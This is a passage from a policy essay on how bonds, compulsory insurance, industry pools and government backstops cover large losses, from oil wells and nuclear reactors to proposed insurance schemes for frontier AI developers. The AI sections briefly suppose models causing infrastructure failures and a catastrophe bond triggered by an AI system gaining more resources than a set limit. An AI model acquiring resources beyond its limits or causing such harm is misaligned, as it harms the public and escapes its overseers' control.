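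The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Oil and Gas* (2019) that the Bureau of Land Management held bonds averaging 2,122 dollars per oil and gas well in 2018, while cleaning up a well typically cost between 20,000 and 145,000 dollars. GAO judged that 84 per cent of the bonds it could match to wells were too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered.

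The bureau would need that money only for the small minority of wells that nobody else cleans up. It identified 89 new ones between July 2017 and April 2019, out of about 96,000 wells. But a company is most likely to abandon its wells when they are old and it has run out of money, so the bonds are weakest for the wells where the bureau needs them. By the end of 2021, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, there were at least 15,913 known orphan wells on federal and tribal land.

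A 2024 rule raised the minimums to 150,000 dollars for a lease bond and 500,000 for a statewide bond, and abolished nationwide bonds. According to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM Final Onshore Oil and Gas Leasing Rule General Fact sheet* (2024), the old bonds gave companies too little incentive to clean up and left taxpayers with the cost when they did not. The average lease bond in GAO's data covered about ten wells, so the new lease minimum comes to about 15,000 dollars per well, still less than GAO's figure for a low-cost clean-up.

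Many companies may never have to meet the new minimums. The Bureau of Land Management has given them until 22 June 2027 to raise existing bonds to the new level, but in June 2026 it proposed going back to 10,000 and 25,000 dollars (Bureau of Land Management 2026). It argued that large bonds tie up capital, and that small operators may be unable to buy them because sureties demand collateral and high premiums. It admitted that smaller bonds could weaken the incentive to clean up, but said that it reviews every bond at least once every five years and can raise those that are too low.

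The bureau's record gives some reason to doubt this. Its policy from 2013 was to carry out reviews every five years, yet GAO found in 2019 that most bonds were still at the legal minimum. The bureau has tightened its reviews since then, so they may work better now. Comments on the proposal closed on 24 August, and no final rule had appeared by mid-November 2026.

KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports that in September 2026 New Mexico raised the minimum bond on state land from between $10,000 and $25,000 to $150,000. Plugging one abandoned well there usually costs at least $100,000. Industry groups say the land office lacks the authority to raise the minimum, and the office has asked a court to confirm its authority.

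### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post a bond before they start a surface mine. The regulator bases the bond on its estimate of the cost of restoring the land and releases it in stages, usually 60 per cent once the company has refilled and reshaped the site and the rest as plants grow back. This is a better design than the oil and gas minimums because the amount depends on the restoration work required.

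The weakness was that regulators could accept a "self-bond", a company's own promise to pay, without collateral. GAO reviewed the rules for mining, oil and gas, wind and solar power, and found that only the rules for surface coal mining allowed self-bonds. According to EHS Daily Advisor, a company could qualify with a credit rating of at least A, a net worth of $10 million, or $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, among other requirements. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth.

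Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, the three largest US coal companies, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by the campaign group Western Organization of Resource Councils, puts their self-bonds at $2.3 billion. Insurance Journal (2016) gave roughly $3.6 billion, based on the companies' securities filings.

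The companies had passed their financial tests when coal was selling well. Falling demand then hurt all of them at once, so their promises lost value just when regulators might have needed them, which is another case of wrong-way risk. Wyoming accepted a $75 million priority claim in place of Arch's promise of about $486 million. The state was lucky that the companies kept mining during their bankruptcies. Peabody and Arch later replaced their self-bonds with other security, so taxpayers avoided most of the possible loss.

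Coal companies must insure against claims for black lung disease, but the Department of Labor let some of them cover the risk themselves. In a summary of a GAO report, the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2020) said that the bankruptcies of Alpha, James River Coal and Patriot Coal had moved $865 million of these liabilities to a public trust fund. The companies' collateral covered 3 per cent of what they owed.

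GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) asked Congress to consider abolishing self-bonds. The Department of the Interior, which oversees the programme, neither agreed nor disagreed.

### Two explosions

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in Texas set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, injured more than 260 and damaged over 150 buildings in the surrounding town. The company had 1 million dollars of liability cover, and Texas law had not required it to have any. The US Chemical Safety Board estimated insured losses at around 230 million dollars. The victims' own insurers and federal disaster aid paid for much of the damage, and victims also sued the companies that had made and sold the fertiliser.

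BP could pay for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill because it was rich. American law required offshore operators to show that they could pay up to 150 million dollars, depending on how much oil they might spill. BP's eventual bill was over 60 billion dollars, about 400 times that maximum. The law also capped most damages, apart from clean-up costs, at 75 million dollars. BP waived the cap and, under pressure from the White House, promised 20 billion dollars to a compensation fund. A small company that had drilled the same well would have been judgment-proof, unable to pay most of the victims' claims.

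### The largest loss that is still probable

Regulators can set an insurance requirement for an accident that has never happened, as the United States does for rocket launches. A company that launches from the country must buy liability cover for its "maximum probable loss", which the Federal Aviation Administration calculates for each launch. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The law caps the cover at 500 million dollars, or less if insurers will not sell that much at a reasonable price.

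By the 3 ÷ n rule, it would take 30 million launches without such a loss to confirm that its probability was that low. The agency instead calculates the probability from where debris could fall and how many people live there. It can do this with some confidence because a rocket's weight, amount of fuel and planned path are known.

Above the insured amount, the government promises to pay up to a further 1.5 billion dollars in 1989 prices, provided that Congress approves the money. The launch company is responsible again for anything beyond that. Congress has renewed the government's promise for a few years at a time.

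### Nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the most developed scheme of this kind. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors when one accident could ruin them, and insurers offered only 60 million dollars of cover. Congress promised another 500 million from the government and capped the combined liability of all parties at 560 million. In the 1970s it began replacing the government's share with a commitment from reactor owners to pay for each other's accidents.

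The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that cover for a large reactor now has three layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of American insurers | $0.5 billion per site | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
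| Surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more for each reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Beyond the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | No set amount | |

The first layer is ordinary insurance, for which the average site paid about 1.5 million dollars in 2025, or 0.3 per cent of the sum insured. At that price, insurers must expect to pay out a full policy less often than once every 330 years or so per site.

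Reactor owners pay for the second layer only if an accident causes more than 500 million dollars in damage. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that every reactor of at least 100 megawatts must then contribute equally, whoever was at fault. An accident that cost the public 5 billion dollars would use up the insurance and leave 4.5 billion, or about 47 million for each reactor. Owners may pay in annual instalments capped at about 25 million dollars per reactor, so the maximum contribution would take more than six years to arrive, and someone would have to lend the money for victims in the meantime.

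If the damage might exceed the first two layers, a court can order the surcharge. The law caps the liability of the reactor's owner and anyone else responsible at the total. Once payments pass 15 per cent of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan that settles which claims come first. Congress has promised to consider whether more relief is necessary, but not to pay any particular amount.

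In return for the cap, the owner gives up most of its legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove that the owner was careless. The policy also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims do not have to work out whose mistake it was. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

Congress has extended the scheme to the end of 2065. For small reactors, the government still promises up to 500 million dollars on top of private cover.

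The first layer has worked well. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, cover was available by the time the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. Over the next 24 years, the insurers paid about 71 million dollars in claims and legal costs, about half of the 140 million then available. The accident released little radiation outside the plant, so it tested the claims process but not the size of the fund. Cleaning up the plant cost nearly 1 billion dollars, which the scheme did not cover. The NRC now requires at least 1.06 billion dollars of separate cleanup insurance at each site.

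No American accident has reached the second layer, but the Fukushima accident of 2011 suggests what would happen if one did. Japan did not cap the owner's liability, but it required only 120 billion yen of cover for each site. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, over 100 times the required cover and roughly seven times the total American cover. The state took control of the owner, Tepco, and advanced the money, so the public had to finance most of the cost even though Tepco's liability was unlimited.

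Critics call the American cap a subsidy, because owners pay nothing for the risk above it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth about 600,000 dollars a year for each reactor, less than 1 per cent of the cost of its electricity. That estimate depends on how likely a very large accident is, which nobody knows well. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends such caps by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so they are better off if a company must carry cover for more than it could pay itself. The argument is strong for a small owner but weaker for a company worth several times the cap.

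### Which losses each instrument can cover

Bonds and compulsory insurance suit different kinds of loss. Every oil well will eventually need plugging, and contractors know roughly what that costs, so a bond can cover it in full. Bonds fell short mainly because officials left the amounts too low or accepted a company's promise to pay instead.

Insurance suits accidents, such as chemical plant explosions, that are common across an industry but rare for any one company, because insurers can estimate how many claims to expect. A competent insurer could have covered the Texas plant for far more than $1 million, but nobody had required its owner to buy more.

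A reactor accident on the scale of Fukushima is too rare for insurers to price from experience and too expensive for them to promise to cover. The public bears part of such a loss, either through an explicit government guarantee or because the law caps what victims can claim. The Price-Anderson Act makes the industry pay a large share first, but this works only because the owners of 94 other reactors could still contribute.

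### Whether assurance made companies safer

Assurance pays victims, but it can also change how companies behave. According to Trout, insurance creates moral hazard, but an insurer that inspects the company, charges more for danger or refuses cover pushes it towards more care. But some insurers have instead underpriced risks to win customers, or coached customers to fill in forms that reduce their liability but not the danger.

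The best evidence of a benefit comes from two studies of frequent, small-scale harm. Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that extended bond requirements to nearly all oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. About 6 per cent of producers left the industry when the rule took effect. Most were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Fewer companies then abandoned their wells or broke groundwater protection rules. Part of this improvement came from the worst companies leaving rather than the rest taking more care, though a regulator might accept either.

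Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied petrol stations with underground fuel tanks. Michigan had a public fund that paid for leaks on the same terms for good and bad tanks. After the state closed it, owners had to find private insurance, and insurers charged more for old and badly designed tanks. The researchers estimate that this change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent. Owners had cover both before and after the change, so the design of the cover mattered as well as its existence.

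The case of the Texas fertiliser plant supports both sides of the debate. According to the Chemical Safety Board, one insurer inspected the plant, found hazards and dropped the company in 2009 when it failed to correct them. The company found another insurer, which does not appear to have inspected the plant itself. An insurer's refusal to cover a company protects the public only if the company cannot operate without insurance, or if every insurer requires the same precautions.

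Nuclear insurers have more power over their customers, because cover is compulsory and few insurers sell it. According to Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent, they send specialist engineers to inspect reactors and share the findings with the owners. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, which share one another's losses. It also requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that carries out its own inspections. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

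Trout argues from this that insurers can regulate rare catastrophes well. The evidence is weaker here than for petrol tanks, because the NRC inspected the same reactors throughout, and nobody can observe how many meltdowns the insurers prevented. The retrospective premiums also give an owner little reason to look after its own reactor, much less than the prospect of losing the reactor does. In the 5 billion dollar accident, an owner with one reactor would pay 47 million, about 1 per cent of the 4.5 billion that the insurance did not cover, whether the accident happened at its own plant or at someone else's.

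The retrospective premiums give every owner a reason to watch the others, but this was not enough to create the institute. Congress passed the law on these premiums in 1975, and the industry founded the institute only in 1979, months after Three Mile Island.

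## Arranging financial cover for AI developers

Congress created an insurance scheme for nuclear reactors, but AI developers have no such scheme, and in late 2026 they could buy very little cover on the open market. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to 50 million dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The maximum payout would cover 2.5 per cent of the 2 billion dollar payment failure in Case A and 0.025 per cent of the 200 billion dollar electricity failure in Case B.

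George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it. He has a product to offer them, but Anthropic's warning to its investors about insurers' capacity supports his account.

Businesses that use AI rely mostly on ordinary policies that do not mention it. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that over 90 per cent of insured AI risk falls under such "silent" cover, and some insurers are preparing to withdraw it. Verisk writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, and in January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes two main versions. One removes cover for physical injury and for harms such as defamation, while the other keeps cover for physical injury.

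By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. One insurer may file in dozens of states, so this is not the number of insurers. Insurers can also file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October to call such exclusions a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh has a financial interest because brokers earn their living by arranging cover, but its prediction of more disputes is plausible. Some exclusions apply to any claim "arising out of" AI output, which could include losses that have little to do with AI.

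Insurers are wary mainly because many customers could claim at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, but not thousands of claims caused by the failure of a widely used model. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified five ways in which AI losses could build up across different types of insurance. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and classed some threats as outside conventional private insurance.

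Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the shortage as an economic problem. It makes four recommendations for building a market in which insurance speeds up AI adoption. This is a sensible aim for ordinary business risks, but such a market would do much less about catastrophes. Faster adoption could also work against safety if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, slow adoption helps keep failures small.

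### Compulsory cover from a specialised insurer

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wants governments to create the missing market by making cover compulsory. He warns against a law that requires many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm but lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would readily sell such policies, but they would make little effort to study the risks and would wait to work out the right price from claims.

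His preferred law would apply only to the few companies that develop the most capable models. Each would need at least about 2 billion dollars of cover for named catastrophes, such as critical infrastructure failures and biological weapons attacks. The insurer could not exclude these events and would need a strong financial rating. It could not be a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner.

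Trout's objection to captives is more about oversight than payment. Alphabet's captive could probably pay out 2 billion dollars, but nobody outside the company would have money at stake in the safety of its models. If the largest companies insured themselves, start-ups might also be unable to find an insurer.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. That is at least 20 times the rate nuclear sites pay. He expects almost no offers much above $500 million, so his proposed law would require cover that nobody currently sells.

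Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. If the developers refused, regulators could force commercial insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. He expects this would cost developers more than a mutual.

A mutual with so few members would take time to build up money. If six developers each paid $200 million a year, the mutual would need about 20 months to collect enough for one full claim of $2 billion. Until then it would need reinsurance, loans or a promise from its members to pay more after an accident.

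Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) develop the idea in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. Their proposed mutual insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool research. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI decided which outsiders could investigate and for how long. A mutual could make access for outside investigators a condition of cover.

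All three work for AIUC, which Kvist co-founded after leaving Anthropic. Much of the detailed case for insurers as overseers therefore comes from people who sell insurance.

### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who sees developers' inability to pay as a central problem, reaches a similar conclusion and does not work for an insurer. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticises plans for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to check developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire such an organisation. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five of them.

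Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own checkers. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008, when issuers of securities could shop for favourable ratings. He proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would have to pay the resulting claims.

Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, illustrates Weil's point. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. Many victims of an AI accident would not be the developer's customers.

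Under Weil's scheme, insurers would write one-year policies and reassess them when a developer started a major training run or published a model's weights. They would charge more for models that were hard to assess, giving developers a reason to be open. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, neither of which requires it to judge whether a model is safe.

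Weil accepts that this fails for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has either. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He would also let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, with the damages in proportion to the catastrophe the developer had risked.

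He argues that insurance would still help with extreme risks, since strong security and containment prevent small accidents as well as large ones. This is true of the failures behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but some precautions reduce only extreme risks. For example, removing dangerous biology from a model's training data might make Case C less likely without preventing any claim that an insurer expects to pay.

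### Making other developers share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers should have to cover the rest. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance, in which guaranty associations protect the customers of a failed insurer by charging the insurers that survive.

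Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Federal deposit insurance uses a similar formula to charge banks. These inputs measure a developer's scale much better than they measure its caution, so a large, cautious developer might pay more than a small, reckless one.

By default, Friedman would have the other developers pay only after the responsible developer has used up its own money. He admits this could be unwise if bankruptcy would put valuable assets into less scrupulous hands. The law could instead set a fixed sum above which the others must contribute, and make the responsible developer repay them over time.

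Neither insurance nor shared liability does anything unless a court first finds a developer liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make this easier. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants strict liability for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill would apply to any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

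- at least 100 deaths, or 500 serious injuries;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least 1 billion dollars of property damage.

Case B would qualify however the model had caused the blackout, whereas under California's SB 53 that would depend on how the model caused it. Counting harm over 12 months would also help with damage that accumulates, though the open-weight fraud, at $50 million a month, would reach only $600 million in a year. A developer that published its weights would be responsible for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from copies. It could not pass its liability to smaller businesses by contract.

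Strict liability strengthens victims' claims but does not provide the money to pay them, so the bill would need to be combined with one of the schemes for cover. Trout sees another reason to do this. If developers were liable only for negligence, courts would tend to judge them by normal industry practice, and a single insurer covering all of them would save money by keeping that practice undemanding.

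### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the insurance industry could also supply cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting catastrophe bonds, which insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happened, the money would pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would eventually get it back.

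The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year. Because nobody knows the true risk, they would also demand four to six times that amount as a reward for taking it:

yearly return = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid 10 million dollars a year, the combined 50 million would support about 350 to 500 million dollars of bonds, enough to cover at most a quarter of Case A. The article forecasts that the market would reach 3 to 5 billion dollars within years if governments made the bonds compulsory, which would still cover no more than 2.5 per cent of Case B.

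The main advantage of cover that investors fund in advance is that the money already exists when the disaster happens. It does not shrink with the developer's share price, and the developer's other creditors can't claim it. But investors who also held AI shares would lose on both at once, so they would want a high return or would bet against technology shares to protect themselves.

The contract must also define what counts as a catastrophe. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more resources than a set limit, is faster, but the event might not match the harm. The article suggests combining the two methods, so that the event moves the money into a protected account and a court then decides whether to release it. It also suggests varying each developer's charge according to an independent safety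 index, which nobody has yet built.

### How much a layered programme would pay

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool and federal reinsurance. In a hypothetical programme without federal reinsurance, a developer might pay the first 500 million dollars of any loss, its insurer the next 2 billion, and five other developers up to 3.5 billion each after that. Together they would cover a loss of up to 20 billion dollars.

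| Billions of dollars | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Commercial insurance | 1.5 | 2 |
| Call on five other developers | 0 | 17.5 |
| Not covered | 0 | 180 |
| **Total loss** | **2** | **200** |

The programme pays for Case A in full if the policy covers it. Trout's law would not require such cover, because a faulty payment service is an ordinary product failure. Without cover, the developer would owe the whole 2 billion dollars, which the larger companies could pay.

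In Case B the programme pays a tenth of the loss, and the developer remains responsible for the other 180 billion dollars. If the developer had 20 billion in total, as in the earlier precaution example, it could pay 19.5 billion before its money ran out. The victims would then receive 39.5 billion, just under a fifth of their losses.

To compensate the victims in full, each of the other five developers would have to pay 35.6 billion instead of 3.5 billion. The technology giants could probably raise that over several years, but most start-ups could not, especially after a disaster that lowered the value of every AI company.

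These figures help show when insurance would make a developer careless. In Case A, insurance cuts the developer's loss from 2 billion dollars to 500 million, so it has less reason to prevent the accident, and the insurer needs to make up for this with inspections and conditions. In Case B, the developer with 20 billion dollars loses everything with or without insurance, so a policy does not weaken its reasons for care. Friedman similarly argues that companies that can't pay already leave the excess to the public, and that his shared liability scheme would move it to competitors who could do something about the risk.

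A legal cap on liability would weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions in Case B. If the law limited all claims to the 20 billion dollars in the programme, much as Price-Anderson limits claims after a nuclear accident, the developer would lose only its share of 500 million dollars. The precaution that costs 300 million dollars a year and halves the risk of Case B would then be worth 1 million dollars a year to the developer, compared with 40 million without the cap.

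### Can insurers price and police AI?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers could do what these proposals ask. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they use the record of insurance against hacking to explain why they expect AI insurers to have great difficulty telling careful developers from careless ones. They expect insurers to base prices on things that are easy to verify, such as a developer's size and the industries it serves.

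Trout replies that even crude prices make risky activity more expensive, and that insurers can refuse cover to companies that skip basic precautions. Some cyber insurers, for example, require customers to protect their accounts with more than a password. He also argues that insurers have priced large attacks fairly well. The NotPetya attack caused about 3 billion dollars of insured losses in 2017, yet cyber insurers in the United States paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims that year.

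That record is weaker evidence than Trout suggests. It is good evidence that insurers charged enough, but little evidence that their customers became harder to hack. Most cyber policies also have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, as Trout acknowledges, so insurers have avoided much of the risk that would be hardest to price. In his own review, insurers coped well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, but suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

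Weil argues that an insurer can price cover without knowing the true probability of a disaster, as long as it can find a price at which it is willing to risk its own money. Insurers began selling cover against hacking while they were still gathering data on losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying a yearly exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme that combines insurance with war-gaming. Such an exercise doesn't require a record of past losses, but it has the same blind spot as a bank stress test.

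Even an insurer that could measure the risk perfectly would struggle to change a developer's behaviour through price alone. At the top rate quoted to Trout, 2 billion dollars of cover would cost 200 million a year. If the insurer halved the premium in return for the precaution in Case B, the developer would save 100 million dollars, a third of what the precaution costs. The insurer's main power is to make the precaution a condition of cover, provided that the developer can't switch to another insurer, as the Texas fertiliser company did.

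The proposals for a single mutual would give it this power, making it in effect a regulator. Trout concedes that such a private body could discourage governments from building their own expertise. He also points out that insurers sometimes develop safety measures that governments later make compulsory, such as airbags.

Conditions can also have unwanted effects. David Sacks, an investor on a White House task force on AI, suggested in October that insurers could enforce the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed in September. In some circumstances, an insurer could refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem under the accord. This would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting it.

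### Rivals in one pool

A mutual or a shared liability scheme also relies on developers to watch one another. In the layered programme, each of the five other developers would lose at most 3.5 billion dollars from Case B, so halving its risk would be worth 7 million dollars a year to each, which is too little for any of them to spend much on inspecting a competitor.

Friedman's version, in which they must cover everything the responsible developer and its insurer can't pay, gives them far more reason to act. The precaution would be worth 71 million dollars a year to each of the five and about 356 million to all five together, which is more than the 300 million it costs. They would therefore gain by funding it jointly, but each would prefer the others to pay, so they would need an agreement. A pool would be a natural place to make one.

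Agreements between competitors bring legal trouble. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* reports that on 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the companies' public support for slower development. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, but argue that competitors may not agree to slow down together. The French developer Mistral accused some of the leading companies of using the moment to strengthen their position in the market. A mutual that all developers had to join could also strengthen established companies' position, by refusing a newcomer cover or charging it too much.

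Friedman thinks that courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but favors writing an exemption into the law to make sure. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Nylen (2026), in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*, reported in September that the American government was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation to account for AI.

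An exemption for sharing test methods and incident reports would be fairly easy to justify, because developers could still compete on price and quality. It would be harder to justify an exemption that let a pool delay an unsafe model, even if only a delay would make the model safe. Requiring the delay would be part of the pool's job as an insurer, but it is also what the four subscribers went to court to stop.

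## What a government can absorb and what it cannot

In the layered insurance programme, Case B left 180 billion dollars of damage with a developer that could pay about a tenth of it. Victims would then turn to the government, which has backed banks for larger sums. No company or insurer can combine a government's powers to borrow for 30 years, raise taxes to repay the debt and, if it has its own currency, create money through its central bank.

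Banks are also unusually easy to rescue, because the authorities can move much of a bank's loss from one party to another. Suppose a bank lent 10 million dollars for an office block that turns out to be worth 6 million. The government can decide whether shareholders, lenders, depositors or taxpayers lose the missing 4 million, mostly by changing entries in accounts, and the building stays the same. Builders did waste labour and materials on offices nobody needed, but they did so before the bank failed. Much of the later damage comes from panic, when banks stop lending to sound businesses, and a promise of money can prevent that.

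### Deposit insurance and emergency lending

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promises to repay each American depositor up to 250,000 dollars per bank. In late 2025 its fund held about 150 billion dollars, or 1.4 per cent of the deposits it insured. That is enough because customers who trust the promise have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, and because the FDIC can collect more after a crisis. At the end of 2009 the fund was almost 21 billion dollars in deficit, and the FDIC refilled it by making banks prepay three years of premiums, about 46 billion dollars. It could also have borrowed from the Treasury.

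Central banks deal with a different problem, a bank that can repay everyone eventually but not today. Take the bank with assets of 100, deposits of 92 and capital of 8, and suppose its customers ask for 30 at once, when borrowers will not repay its loans for years. The central bank creates 30 of new money and lends it to the bank, taking some of the loans as security. The bank now owes 62 to depositors and 30 to the central bank, and its capital is still 8. When borrowers repay their loans, the bank repays the central bank, and the new money disappears.

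Emergency lending by a central bank works only if the loans can be repaid. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent to banks against government bonds at face value, although their market price was well below it. Borrowing peaked at almost 170 billion dollars. The Federal Reserve took little risk because the bonds would pay out in full at maturity.

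### The rescues of 2008

In 2008 the Federal Reserve's total assets rose from about 0.9 trillion dollars in early September to over 2 trillion by December, largely because of emergency lending. In October Congress authorised the Treasury to spend another 700 billion dollars. The Treasury invested about 245 billion of it in banks and eventually got back about 275 billion. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury also committed up to 182 billion dollars to the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities, and they recovered more than they had paid out.

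The public made money on these rescues because prices recovered once the panic ended. But more than 8 million Americans lost their jobs in the recession, and the banks' repayments did not give them back their lost years of work. Governments had shifted and delayed the financial losses, but they could not recover goods and services that people never produced.

### Closing a bank over a weekend

A government can also keep a bank running while letting its owners lose everything. On Friday 10 March 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and put the FDIC in charge of its assets and debts. On Sunday the authorities promised all depositors full access to their money the next morning. On Monday the FDIC reopened it as a temporary "bridge" bank with a new chief executive. Two weeks later First Citizens, another bank, bought most of it.

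Shareholders and unsecured lenders got no protection. The FDIC estimated the cost to its fund at about 20 billion dollars and recovered much of that through a special charge on larger banks. Over the same weekend, the Bank of England sold the bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for one pound.

The authorities could do this quickly because a deposit is an entry in a bank's records, and the law lets the FDIC transfer those records and the duty to pay. The British sale also required a second authority that knew about the subsidiary, had legal power over it and wanted to help.

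### Ireland's guarantee

A government can promise more than it can pay. On the night of 29 September 2008, Irish ministers decided to guarantee almost all the debts of six banks for two years, a total of about 440 billion euros, or more than twice Ireland's annual output. Officials believed the banks were short of cash but solvent, and that a big enough promise would calm lenders without costing much.

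Ireland's banks had lost enormous sums on property loans. The government put about 64 billion euros into them, or 40 per cent of a year's output. Tax revenue fell by nearly a third between 2007 and 2009 because much of it had come from the same property boom. Ireland also used the euro, so it could not create money itself. In 2010 its budget deficit reached about 32 per cent of output, and investors would no longer lend to the government at a rate it could afford. That November Ireland accepted a package of 85 billion euros, with 67.5 billion from the European Union, the International Monetary Fund and three neighbouring countries and the rest from its own reserves.

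Ireland's public debt rose from about a quarter of annual output in 2007 to about 120 per cent in 2012. The country was able to recover and leave the rescue programme at the end of 2013 partly because richer institutions abroad had survived the crisis and were willing to lend.

### Terrorism insurance

Governments have also absorbed losses that began outside banks. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave airlines 5 billion dollars in cash and up to 10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage. It also created a fund for victims, which paid families who gave up the right to sue the airlines an average of about 2 million dollars for each death.

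Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Building projects stopped because lenders required that cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). In late 2002 Congress created a backstop, a promise to bear losses beyond what private parties can pay. Insurers had to offer terrorism cover, and the government agreed to share the largest losses.

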